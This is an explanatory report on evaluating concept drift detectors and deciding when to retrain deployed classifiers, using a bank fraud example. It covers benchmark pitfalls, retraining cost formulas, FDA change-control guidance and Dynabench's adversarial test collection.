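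*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) shows that these runs of identical labels can make a useless detector look good. The experiment used a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since its last reset. A fake detector reset it at random, with probability ρ after each example. With ρ = 0, the classifier never resets, so it predicts the majority class and is right 58% of the time. With ρ = 1, it resets after every example, so it always predicts the previous label, like the no-change classifier, and is right 85% of the time. Between these settings, accuracy rose with the number of alarms, although the alarms were unrelated to drift. If the labels had been independent, with the same overall frequencies, going from no alarms to constant alarms would have lowered accuracy from 58% to 51%.

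Many published methods did worse than no-change. Žliobaitė ran eleven stream classifiers on the data, and only two beat no-change, with accuracies of 88.6% and 86.7%. A Hoeffding Adaptive Tree reached 83.6%, and a classifier with DDM reached 82.7%. Bifet and colleagues collected the accuracies other researchers had reported for 16 new methods. Only six beat no-change, and one of those six was tested on only part of the data.

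The result also suggests another explanation for some earlier successes. Ross and colleagues found that adding a drift detector made two classifiers significantly more accurate on Electricity, but they were unsure whether it was detecting abrupt changes or accumulated gradual drift. It may have detected neither. Any reset makes a classifier rely more on recent examples, which could improve accuracy on this dataset because recent labels resemble the next one.

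Albert Bifet, one of the inventors of ADWIN, took the argument further in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). According to *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (de Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020), he found that a trigger that fired at regular intervals gave better results than some leading detectors on Electricity and on Forest Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest on small plots of land. Researchers still use Electricity to test adaptation. *AIBL* (2026) does, but it doesn't measure how fast its method recovers from drift, because the dataset doesn't mark when drift occurred.

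### Temporal kappa

Accuracy alone hides the comparison with no-change. Bifet and colleagues therefore proposed a score that later became known as temporal kappa:

(p − p_nc)/(1 − p_nc)

Here p is the classifier's accuracy and p_nc is the accuracy of the no-change classifier on the same stream. A classifier scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it matches the no-change classifier, and below 0 if it does worse. A positive score is the fraction by which it reduces the no-change classifier's error rate.

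On Electricity, *The Window Dilemma* gives accuracies of 84.8% for no-change, 88.3% for the Adaptive Random Forest and 76.3% for Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Their temporal kappas are

- Adaptive Random Forest: (0.883 − 0.848)/(1 − 0.848) = 0.23
- Naive Bayes: (0.763 − 0.848)/(1 − 0.848) = −0.56

The forest makes 23% fewer mistakes than the no-change classifier, and Naive Bayes makes 56% more. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, has the same form but replaces p_nc with the accuracy of random guesses that use each label as often as the classifier does. Naive Bayes scores 0.49 by that measure, which looks respectable.

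Temporal kappa can also mislead when one label is rare. On the ozone data in *The Window Dilemma*, no-change is right 90.2% of the time and the Adaptive Random Forest 92.3%, which gives the forest a temporal kappa of 0.21. But always predicting the majority class is also right 92.3% of the time, and the forest's Cohen's kappa is 0.04. No-change has a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, the best of any method tested, because it predicts some of the rare days. Bifet and colleagues recommend reporting both kappas, and *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2015) proposes a combined measure.

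No-change, which predicts that each label will repeat the previous one, can score well on a stream that drifts. Suppose 10% of labels are 1 in the first half of a stream and 90% in the second half, and the labels within each half are independent. The two labels are equally common overall, so always predicting the same one is right half the time. No-change is right 82% of the time, and its whole advantage comes from the drift. Read (2018) proves more generally that the examples in a drifting stream cannot be independent if nobody knows when a drift will happen, because earlier examples are evidence about which concept is now in force. In this example, a moving majority, which predicts the most common of the last 100 labels, would be right nearly 90% of the time. It is a harder baseline to beat than no-change when a stream drifts but neighbouring labels are otherwise unrelated.

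### Swapping the detector for a random one

Most drift-aware methods combine a detector with a classifier, and a good result might come from either. De Almeida and colleagues separated their effects by replacing the detector with random alarms and leaving everything else unchanged. The methods they tested included a single Hoeffding tree that starts again after each alarm, and Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble of 30 Hoeffding trees that replaces its worst tree when its detector, ADWIN, raises an alarm. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct.

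| Data | No-change | Tree, random alarms | Tree, DDM | Ensemble, random alarms | Ensemble, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.3 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| Nebraska weather | 68.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| Flight delays | 58.1 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| Forest Covertype | 95.1 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 91.7 |
| Poker hands | 74.5 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| STAGGER (artificial) | 62.0 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
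| Hyperplane (artificial) | 49.9 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 93.3 |

On Electricity and the weather data, the ensemble scores about four to seven points higher than a single tree, and replacing ADWIN's alarms with random ones makes almost no difference, so the gain there comes from having many trees. On the poker data, however, the ensemble scores eight points higher with ADWIN's alarms than with random ones. On Forest Covertype the difference is nearly four points, but the ensemble still scores lower than the no-change baseline.

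The comparison somewhat favours the random alarms, because de Almeida and colleagues chose the alarm rate that gave the best accuracy on each dataset. For the weather and flight data, the best rate was zero, so the tree in those rows never reset. Even with this advantage, random alarms clearly lost to DDM on the two artificial streams, which had known changes in concept. DDM therefore works on the kind of drift it was designed to detect, but it is unclear how often the popular real datasets contain such drift.

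### Forests retrained on a timetable

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, February 2026) made a broader comparison, using prequential evaluation to test 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples. The researchers attached DDM, ADWIN, IBDD and two versions of D3 to Naive Bayes and to a Hoeffding tree, and reset the classifier after every alarm. The other methods included the same two classifiers with scheduled resets and three ordinary random forests. One forest trained only on the first 100 examples. The others retrained at fixed intervals, usually every 50 examples, either on the latest batch or on all the examples so far.

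They ranked the methods on each stream and took the median rank. The other columns of the table give percentages correct.

| Method | Median rank | Electricity | INSECTS, abrupt | INSECTS, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | 2 | 88.3 | 71.4 | 58.7 |
| Aggregated Mondrian Forest (no detector) | 3 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| Forest retrained on all past data | 3 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 55.0 |
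| Forest retrained on recent data | 4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 58.4 |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | 9 | 86.1 | 60.5 | 52.5 |
| Naive Bayes, timetabled resets | 12 | 86.3 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Naive Bayes with DDM | 14 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 52.5 |
| Forest trained once | 14 | 62.6 | 55.8 | 19.3 |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 17 | 76.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| No-change | 22 | 84.8 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

The INSECTS streams come from a sensor that records flying insects, and the task is to sort the insects into six classes. The experimenters changed the temperature, which changes how the insects fly, so these are among the few real streams with a known cause of drift. On the incremental stream, the forest trained once on 100 examples is right only 19.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The forest that keeps retraining on recent data reaches 58.4%, so some form of adaptation is clearly necessary here. The small training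 set can explain only part of the gap, since 100 examples were enough for 55.8% on the abrupt stream.

It is less clear whether adaptation requires a detector. The Aggregated Mondrian Forest, an ensemble of trees that learns continuously without a detector, came close to the Adaptive Random Forest, which has one on every tree. All four forests that kept learning ranked well above every standalone classifier with a detector. With Naive Bayes, scheduled resets beat resets triggered by DDM on nine of the 11 streams, and the two methods differed only in the trigger.

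The two exceptions were the INSECTS streams, where DDM won by 7 and 13 points. These wins are weak evidence that detectors help where drift is real, because a slower timetable might have matched DDM. The timetable reset Naive Bayes every 60 examples, which left only about ten examples of each class to learn from, and on the incremental stream that was worse than never resetting.

### Giving every method the same updates

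The stream learners had an advantage in these tests because they could update after every example, while the retrained forests could update only on scheduled dates. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl therefore reran the two online forests, updating them only as often as the retrained forests.

| Stream | Adaptive Random Forest, updating always | Adaptive Random Forest, updating rarely | Best retrained forest |
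|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 88.3 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Forest Covertype | 89.4 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| INSECTS, abrupt | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.8 |
| INSECTS, incremental | 58.7 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| Rialto | 72.8 | 63.3 | 81.3 |

With equal updates, a retrained forest was the most accurate method on each of the 11 streams. The forest trained on all past data was best on eight, so old examples helped more than they hurt on most of these streams. The forest trained only on recent data was best on the other three, which were Electricity and both INSECTS streams.

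The Adaptive Random Forest lost nearly 20 points on Forest Covertype, where neighbouring examples usually have the same label, but only two on incremental INSECTS, where they rarely do. Much of its original lead on Forest Covertype therefore seems to have come from seeing the previous example's label before each prediction. The bank could not count on that advantage because most fraud labels arrive a month late, so the second test is closer to its situation.

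Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than drift-awareness, and they ask what a detector is for if keeping data and retraining works best. The evidence for the first claim is strong on these streams, but the second goes further than their experiments support, because they never attached a detector to an ordinary random forest. A decisive test would compare a forest that retrains on a fixed schedule with the same forest retraining the same number of times after alarms. The closest test is by de Almeida and colleagues, who replaced ADWIN with random alarms and found that the detector helped on some datasets but not on others.

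All the methods also ran with default settings, which avoids tuning on the test data but may have held some detectors back. The handling of the first few examples affected the scores too. In the main results, a retrained forest predicts the majority class until its first training date. When the experimenters instead trained it on the first batch and left that batch out of the score, its accuracy rose from 82.3% to 91.6% on the smallest stream, where the task is to identify people by their typing.

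Retraining on all past data requires storing all of it. On the Electricity dataset, it means retraining about 900 times on an average of 23,000 examples, which is 450 times as many examples as a single pass through the stream. The total grows with the square of the stream's length. A bank with 100,000 payments a day would have to retrain less often or sample its history, and privacy rules may require it to delete old payment records.

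An alarm can be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy, for instance by prompting the bank's investigators to warn cardholders or change the rules that block payments. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl accept that detection has a purpose, but think its purpose should be to explain where and how the data have changed.

### Scoring the alarms themselves

If the purpose of a detector is to report changes, the natural way to judge it is to compare its alarms with the true times of the changes. Researchers do this on streams where they know those times, but they combine the results in different ways. A common summary is the mean time ratio:

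(mean time between false alarms / mean detection delay) × (1 − share of drifts missed)

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, published in November 2026, shows how much this score depends on the model that supplies the errors. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, three detectors monitored three different classifiers:

| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
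| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM was the best detector with Naive Bayes and by far the worst with a Hoeffding tree. Even with Naive Bayes, it missed 70% of the drifts and took about 2,700 examples to find the others, though it gave only one false alarm in about 238,000 examples. ADWIN had a much lower score, but it missed 40% of the drifts and took about 520 examples to find the others. A bank that can tolerate an occasional false alarm would probably prefer ADWIN.

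The benchmark's own score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the product of the share of drifts found, the share of alarms that are not false, and 1 minus the average delay as a fraction of the longest acceptable delay. If a detector finds 8 of 10 drifts, raises 2 false alarms and averages a quarter of the longest acceptable delay, its score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. Repeated alarms about the same drift do not lower the score.

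This score penalizes a detector that sounds alarms at fixed intervals, regardless of the data, much more than accuracy does. Suppose a stream of 100,000 examples has 10 drifts, the longest acceptable delay is 1,000 examples, and the detector sounds an alarm every 500 examples. It detects every drift in time but also raises 180 false alarms, so its score is only about 0.04.

The main experiment covers 10 detectors and 16 datasets, which include both artificial streams and versions of INSECTS. The errors given to the detectors all come from one simple model, run with nine different settings, so that the choice of classifier doesn't decide the outcome. The model divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. ADWIN found the largest share of drifts but gave many false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley gave few false alarms but were slow to detect drift.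 No detector was best on every measure, and DDM's score varied more than most with the model's settings.

Using one model makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but it does not show which detector suits the bank's own classifier. Cerqueira and colleagues tested this in their benchmark by relabelling one class in the Electricity data and monitoring five classifiers. Their score, F1, is high only if both precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of drifts found) are high.

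| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive Random Forest | Online boosting | Online bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| STEPD | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| HDDM-W | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| ADWIN | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| CUSUM | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

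SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent results with older ones, do fairly well with every classifier, and Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods is largely preserved across classifiers. This holds for the leaders but not for every method, since Page-Hinkley goes from useless to nearly the best when the classifier is an online boosting ensemble. CUSUM and Page-Hinkley score zero with the Adaptive Random Forest, which fits the earlier finding that such a forest can recover before enough errors accumulate. A bank can use a benchmark to shortlist methods, but it should test them with its own classifier before choosing one.

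The scores are also low in absolute terms. The best average F1 across the seven datasets was 0.37 when one class was abruptly relabelled, 0.31 when one class became rarer, and 0.26 when high values of one feature disappeared. The GMA detector caught every gradual relabelling, but more than 90% of its alarms were false.

Cerqueira and colleagues tuned the detectors before producing these figures. For each dataset, they tried 30 random settings per detector on the other six datasets and kept the best, so no detector was tuned on the stream used to test it. Tuning improved most detectors, though not SEED, and accounted for much of STEPD's strong result. *The Window Dilemma* and the November benchmark both used default settings, so their results may understate how well detectors like STEPD can perform.

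Results are hard to compare across papers because the same name can refer to different measures. Suppose a detector gives 40 alarms in 100,000 examples and 32 of them are false. The November benchmark defines the false alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false, which gives 0.8. Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per unit of time, which gives 0.32 per 1,000 examples. A third definition, the inverse of the average gap between false alarms, gives about 0.0003.

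### Is accuracy evidence of good detection?

On most real streams nobody knows when the drifts happened, so researchers often judge a detector by the accuracy of the classifier it resets. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, tested whether this works. The experiments used an artificial detector that raised alarms at random. Each of 500 synthetic streams had 500 batches of 200 examples and between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts. The system trained a classifier on the first batch and rebuilt it only when the detector raised an alarm.

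Classifier accuracy was most closely related to the share of drifts the detector missed, and was higher when the detector missed fewer. But higher accuracy also went with more false alarms and with alarms further from any real drift. This pattern held across five types of classifier. Choosing a detector by accuracy would therefore tend to favor one that rarely misses a drift but often raises false alarms.

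The design understates the harm that false alarms often do. The classifier could learn only when an alarm sounded, and the first classifier had trained on a single batch, so replacing it unnecessarily lost very little. A bank that unnecessarily replaced a classifier trained on a year of payments would lose much more. The alarm rate also matched the true rate of drift in every stream, so the experiments didn't test detectors that fire far too often.

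The relation between detection quality and accuracy depended on how the streams were made. Komorniczak compared seven generators of artificial streams. With four of them, drifts visibly reduced accuracy, and accuracy was related to detection quality. The relation was weak with SEA and almost disappeared with Sine and Agrawal, whose drifts hardly affected the classifier, so detecting them made little difference to accuracy. All three generators are standard tests for detectors.

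### Artificial streams, real streams and mixtures

Khan and Sadaoui give the usual reason for testing on both artificial and real streams. Artificial streams have drifts at known points, which allows exact scoring, while real streams have the noise and ambiguity found in practice. But results on one kind do not always hold on the other. DDM clearly beat random resets on STAGGER and Hyperplane, but it barely beat them on the weather and flight data and did worse than them on the poker data.

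When Cerqueira and colleagues added three artificial streams to their benchmark, the detectors SEED, STEPD and ABCD again had the best scores in most tests. But gradual drifts were harder to detect than abrupt ones on the real datasets, while nearly every detector scored higher on gradual drifts on the artificial streams. On the artificial stream SEA, for example, ADWIN's F1 was 0.04 for abrupt drifts and 0.54 for gradual ones. Artificial streams may therefore be reasonable for comparing detectors but poor for predicting how well a detector will work on real data.

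Cerqueira and colleagues added artificial drift to real data, which keeps the complicated relations between real features. However, they shuffled the data first, removing its temporal dependence. Their false-alarm figures therefore come from streams without the bursts and daily cycles that cause many false alarms in practice. They list keeping this structure as future work.

The bank could run such a test on its own records without shuffling them. It could take several months in which investigators found no new type of fraud and, starting on a chosen date, change some of the frauds from foreign to domestic shops. Replaying the altered records with the real label delays would show how long each detector takes to detect the change. Replaying the unaltered records would give a count of false alarms, though some of those might be real changes that the investigators had missed.

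## When is it worth retraining a deployed model?

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show that retraining is worth the money. Retraining takes computing time, staff have to prepare the data and test the new classifier, and a faulty replacement could do more harm than the old one. The bank should therefore retrain only when it expects retraining to prevent losses larger than these costs.

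### The best interval under steady ageing

Suppose each retraining costs C, and the daily loss from using an ageing classifier instead of a fresh one grows by r each day. If the bank retrains every T days, the loss between retrainings adds up to rT²/2. The average daily cost is therefore

C/T + rT/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2C/r)

With C = $2,000 and r = $10 per day per day, T is 20 days. The bank then spends an average of $100 a day on retraining and loses an average of $100 a day to ageing. The exact interval doesn't matter much, since retraining every 10 or 40 days would only raise the total cost from $200 to $250 a day.

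At the best interval, the total loss from ageing since the last retraining equals the cost of one retraining, C, here $2,000. The bank could therefore keep a running total of these losses and retrain when it reaches C, without knowing r in advance.

Only losses from staleness count here, and the bank can measure them by testing an older and a newer classifier on the same recent payments. If the older classifier's training data ended 20 days earlier and it costs the bank $200 more a day, then r, the increase in daily cost for each day of staleness, is about $10.

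### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that losses grow steadily. If an abrupt drift adds $500 a day in losses, a bank that retrains every 20 days will wait 10 days on average and lose $5,000. An alarm after two days would reduce the loss to $1,000 if the bank could retrain at once.

Delayed labels make every new classifier out of date on its first day. A 30-day delay raises the average cost by 30r, or $300 a day. The best retraining interval is still 20 days, because retraining more often cannot reduce this added cost. Getting labels one day earlier would save $10 a day.

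New data may also be too scarce to train on, as they often are after a reset. Suppose a classifier trained on a small recent sample starts with an excess loss of $150 a day. Replacing the old classifier before its fifteenth day would then increase the loss.

### Timetables and alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by two alarms, in 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm went off when the average error over a recent window passed a threshold, and the other used the ADWIN drift detector. Each rule could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model came into use only after a delay. The table gives average accuracy after the drift began on an artificial stream, with the model frozen between retrainings.

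| Rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a timetable clearly worked best under abrupt and gradual drift. The threshold rule used 66 to 77% of its retrainings before the drift, in response to noise. The ADWIN detector triggered too few retrainings, using only 30% of its allowed number under gradual drift. Retraining in response to alarms did better than the timetable under recurring drift, but the difference could be due to chance.

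The design favoured the timetable in two ways. A bank that had wasted its retrainings on false alarms could usually pay for another after a real drift, but Dasari's threshold rule could not trigger one. The accuracy figures also don't include the benefit of the retrainings ADWIN saved.

Delays can also disrupt a retraining schedule. In one setting, retraining was due every 500 examples, but each new model took 520 examples to come into use. No retraining could start while another was in progress, so the system skipped every second scheduled retraining. A bank that schedules retraining every 20 days but takes 21 days to approve each model would retrain only every 40 days.

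When the model also took a small training step after every example, accuracy on the artificial stream was about 77% under every retraining rule, including never retraining. But the experiments used a linear classifier and immediate labels, so this result may not apply to a bank that waits a month for most labels.

Dasari also considered a dataset of 590,000 payments but rejected it for the main experiment. The distributions of 190 of its 428 features had shifted, yet models did not consistently become less accurate. In 51 of 54 trial settings, ADWIN used up its retrainings on false alarms before the drift point. Dasari suggests as future work that a bank could combine the two approaches by retraining on a regular timetable and reserving a few extra retrainings for strong alarms.

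### Putting a price on staleness

Ordinary drift alarms don't account for the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes a method called CARA that does. It uses an old model's mistakes on recent data to estimate the cost of keeping that model, giving more weight to mistakes on data similar to the cases users now want predicted. If the prices of studio flats change, for example, a firm that appraises mansions has little reason to retrain its model.

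CARA then subtracts the same estimate for the model's training data, so that a task that was always hard isn't mistaken for an ageing model. One version retrains when the result passes a threshold, another when the running total of results does, and a third at regular intervals. All three learn their settings from past data, taking the cost of retraining into account.

The table shows how far each method's total cost exceeded the lowest possible cost, averaged over a range of retraining costs. Circle is an artificial stream with gradual drift.

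| Method | Electricity | Flight delays | Forest Covertype | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA with a threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% | 46% |
| Retrain when current staleness reaches the retraining cost | 11% | 9% | 26% | 185% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% | 109% |
| DDM | 157% | 100% | 57% | 116% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% | 351% |

The simple rule in the second row needs no past data, yet it nearly matches CARA on the three real datasets. It does badly on Circle, where small losses accumulate for a long time before any single one is as large as the cost of retraining.

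Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's averages do not support their claim that CARA was more accurate than the drift detectors on real data while retraining less often. ADWIN was more accurate than CARA's threshold version on all three datasets, with 80% accuracy against 66% on Forest Covertype. On the flight data, CARA and DDM were both 60% accurate, but CARA retrained about 28 times and DDM about 11 times.

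CARA's advantage is therefore in total cost, but that comparison is biased towards CARA because the total uses CARA's own estimate of staleness. The estimate may be too high for the random forests in these tests. A random forest usually makes few mistakes on its own training data, so subtracting them barely corrects for the difficulty of the task.

### Forecasting future loss

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, tried to forecast losses. Their method tests each stored model on the data that arrived after its training. It then fits a linear regression to predict the error rate from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and measures of how far the data have shifted. It uses this regression to forecast the total cost of retraining now and of waiting. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it compares the 95th percentiles of the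 two costs and chooses the option with the lower value.

The forecasting method had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the flight data. The forecasting method's cost was 18% lower than the best alternative's on wildlife photographs, 8% lower on an artificial stream, 5% lower on Electricity and less than 1% lower on the other three.

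Unlike a drift detector, the method takes the cost of retraining into account. On the Electricity dataset, it retrained an average of 2.5 times when the cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high, while one version of ADWIN retrained 1.2 times in both cases. At the low cost, the best possible schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy, compared with the method's 75%, so the method retrained too rarely. It also cannot predict an abrupt drift unlike anything in its records.

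Regol and colleagues give an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over T periods:

T − √(α/L)

In the formula, α is the cost of retraining relative to the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period, and L is the maximum change in the error rate from using training data one period newer. The formula's limit on the number of retrainings is slightly too low when α is small. Suppose T = 10, α = 0.005 and each period of ageing adds 0.01 to the error rate. Retraining every period is then worthwhile, but the formula limits the number of retrainings to nine.

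When retraining is expensive, a direct calculation gives a tighter limit than the published formula, which rules out retraining only when α is above 0.81. A model retrained in period a can reduce the error rate by at most aL in each of the remaining 11 − a periods. The total reduction is therefore at most 30L, or 0.30 in this example, so no retraining is worthwhile if α is above 0.30.

A fixed schedule and an adaptive rule are easiest to compare when both retrain equally often. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) includes such a comparison, with delayed labels. The paper's system is a contextual bandit, which learns from earlier decisions which action works best in each situation. It outperformed several common rules, including a fixed schedule that retrained equally often.

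The bank can also recalibrate the model, which takes less work than full retraining. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares leaving a loan model unchanged, recalibrating it periodically, and retraining it on the latest three years of data. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks cases by risk. It could be enough if fraud doubles while fraudsters' methods stay the same, but it would not help a classifier that ranks the wrong payments as risky.

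### Testing the new model against the old one

A newly trained classifier may be worse than the one in use, so the bank should test both on the same payments before switching. The test payments should be more recent than either classifier's training data. If the test needs ten days of payments and labels take 30 days, the new classifier's training data must end 40 days before the decision. By the earlier formula, holding back those ten days costs $100 a day. The bank could retrain on them after the test, but it would then be using an untested version.

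Suppose the ten days contain 2,900 frauds, and each classifier may raise the same number of alerts. The old one catches 1,740 frauds and the new one 1,827. They have 1,600 of these in common, so the old classifier alone catches 140 and the new one alone catches 227. If frauds were independent, the difference of 87 would have a standard error of about √(140 + 227), or 19, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the classifiers were tested on separate samples, the standard error would be about 37. Frauds come in bursts, however, so the bank should also compare how many compromised cards each classifier identifies.

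The labels may favour the old classifier, because investigators check the payments that it flags. If only the new classifier would have flagged a fraud, the fraud may go unnoticed and the new classifier's alert may be counted as a false alarm. To reduce this bias, the bank can run the new classifier in the background and ask investigators to check a sample of its alerts.

Ten recent days of payments cannot show whether the new classifier still recognises holiday shopping or an older type of fraud. To test this, the bank needs to keep a set of historical payments that neither classifier was trained on. Some of the old labels may no longer apply after a real drift, so if the new classifier scores lower on this set, the bank needs to examine the errors before rejecting it.

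The retained set can also reveal a slow decline across many updates. If the bank accepts every classifier that scores within one point of its predecessor, 18 updates in a year could lower the score by 18 points. The bank would prevent this by also comparing each new classifier with the first approved one, just as a fixed baseline reveals slow drift.

An overall score can hide a loss in one group. In the example, the share of frauds caught rises from 60% to 63%. Suppose 90% of the frauds are domestic, and the share caught rises to 65% at home but falls to 45% abroad. The overall figure is still 63%, but customers who travel are much less protected than before. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the same warning in draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, and adds that poor performance in a group could make a device unsafe for that group. Small groups need larger or longer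 tests, because a catch rate of 60% measured on only 29 frauds has a standard error of about nine points.

Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* that retraining a whole model may alter its predictions for kinds of input that have not drifted. Their method divides the inputs into clusters, monitors each with ADWIN and adapts only where it finds a change. It reduced retraining effort by up to 75% with competitive accuracy. The test suited the method, because the researchers created the drift by changing clusters of the data.

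### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

A regulator may have to approve changes to a model used in a medical device. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement would make frequent retraining impractical.

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes an alternative. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The plan has three parts:

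- a description of the specific changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Slides from a January 2025 FDA webinar on an earlier final version of the guidance give examples of suitable changes. A manufacturer might retrain a model on new data from the same patient population, extend the device to images from another make of scanner, or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. The protocol should set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data.

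One example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make it faster as long as its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it classifies correctly) stay above set levels. A retrained version is 20% faster and performs statistically equivalently to the original, so it needs no new submission. Using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug does need one, because the plan does not cover that change. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a planned change that fails its own pass marks also needs a new submission. The guidance is not legally binding.

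The FDA's approach includes a fixed baseline. The risk assessment compares the device with each change to the unchanged device, and also covers the combined effect of all the changes. When another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to the device, the comparison uses the version from before any changes under the plan, so a series of small declines cannot lower the standard for later products.

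Advance approval does not allow a device to learn freely from its patients. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had authorised change plans through all three main routes to market but had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the agency said that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was a priority for the next 12 months.

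FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) explains that approval tests on past data or fixed benchmarks can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will perform as patients, clinical practice and equipment change. The agency asked manufacturers and hospitals how they measure performance in use, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond to a decline. It said the document was for discussion and set no policy.

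In August 2026, the FDA asked similar questions about generative AI in another discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the consultancy Innolitics, the options include repeating the approval tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and monitoring for drift. A manufacturer would test a modified device on the same capabilities as the original, using the results from before approval as the baseline.

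## How does Dynaboard compare old and new models as tests change?

A model's earlier results are a useful baseline only while the test stays the same. Researchers often change the tests they use to compare language models, because new models soon score so highly that an old test can no longer separate them. Dynabench is a website where people write new test examples that fool current models. Dynaboard, an addition to Dynabench, lets researchers run older models on the new tests. The bank faces a similar problem when it compares last year's classifier with this year's.

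### Tests written to fool current models

Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench in September 2020. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) explains that benchmarks were becoming obsolete faster and faster. Models took about 18 years to reach human-level scores on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only about a year to beat people on GLUE, a set of language tests. Models with excellent scores still made mistakes no person would make.

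Dynabench collects examples in rounds, through a process called adversarial data collection. The organisers of a task choose one or more of the best current models as targets. A person writes an example meant to make a target predict wrongly, and sees its prediction almost at once. For instance, they might write a glowing restaurant review that says it "stinks" not to be able to return soon, hoping the model will label it negative. Other people then check that the writer's label is correct. The examples become a dataset for testing and training, and once new models get most of them right, the organisers can start another round with those models as targets.

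*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the first four tasks. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. The other two tasks are judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, and recognising hate speech. The error rate in the table is the share of examples on which other people confirmed that the model was wrong.

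| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 34% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 44% |

These rates depend on how hard people tried and which models they faced, so they are not estimates of how often a model fails in ordinary use. But they show that high scores on older tests were misleading. Models that were more than 90% accurate on two standard inference datasets were at most 50% accurate on the second and third adversarial rounds.

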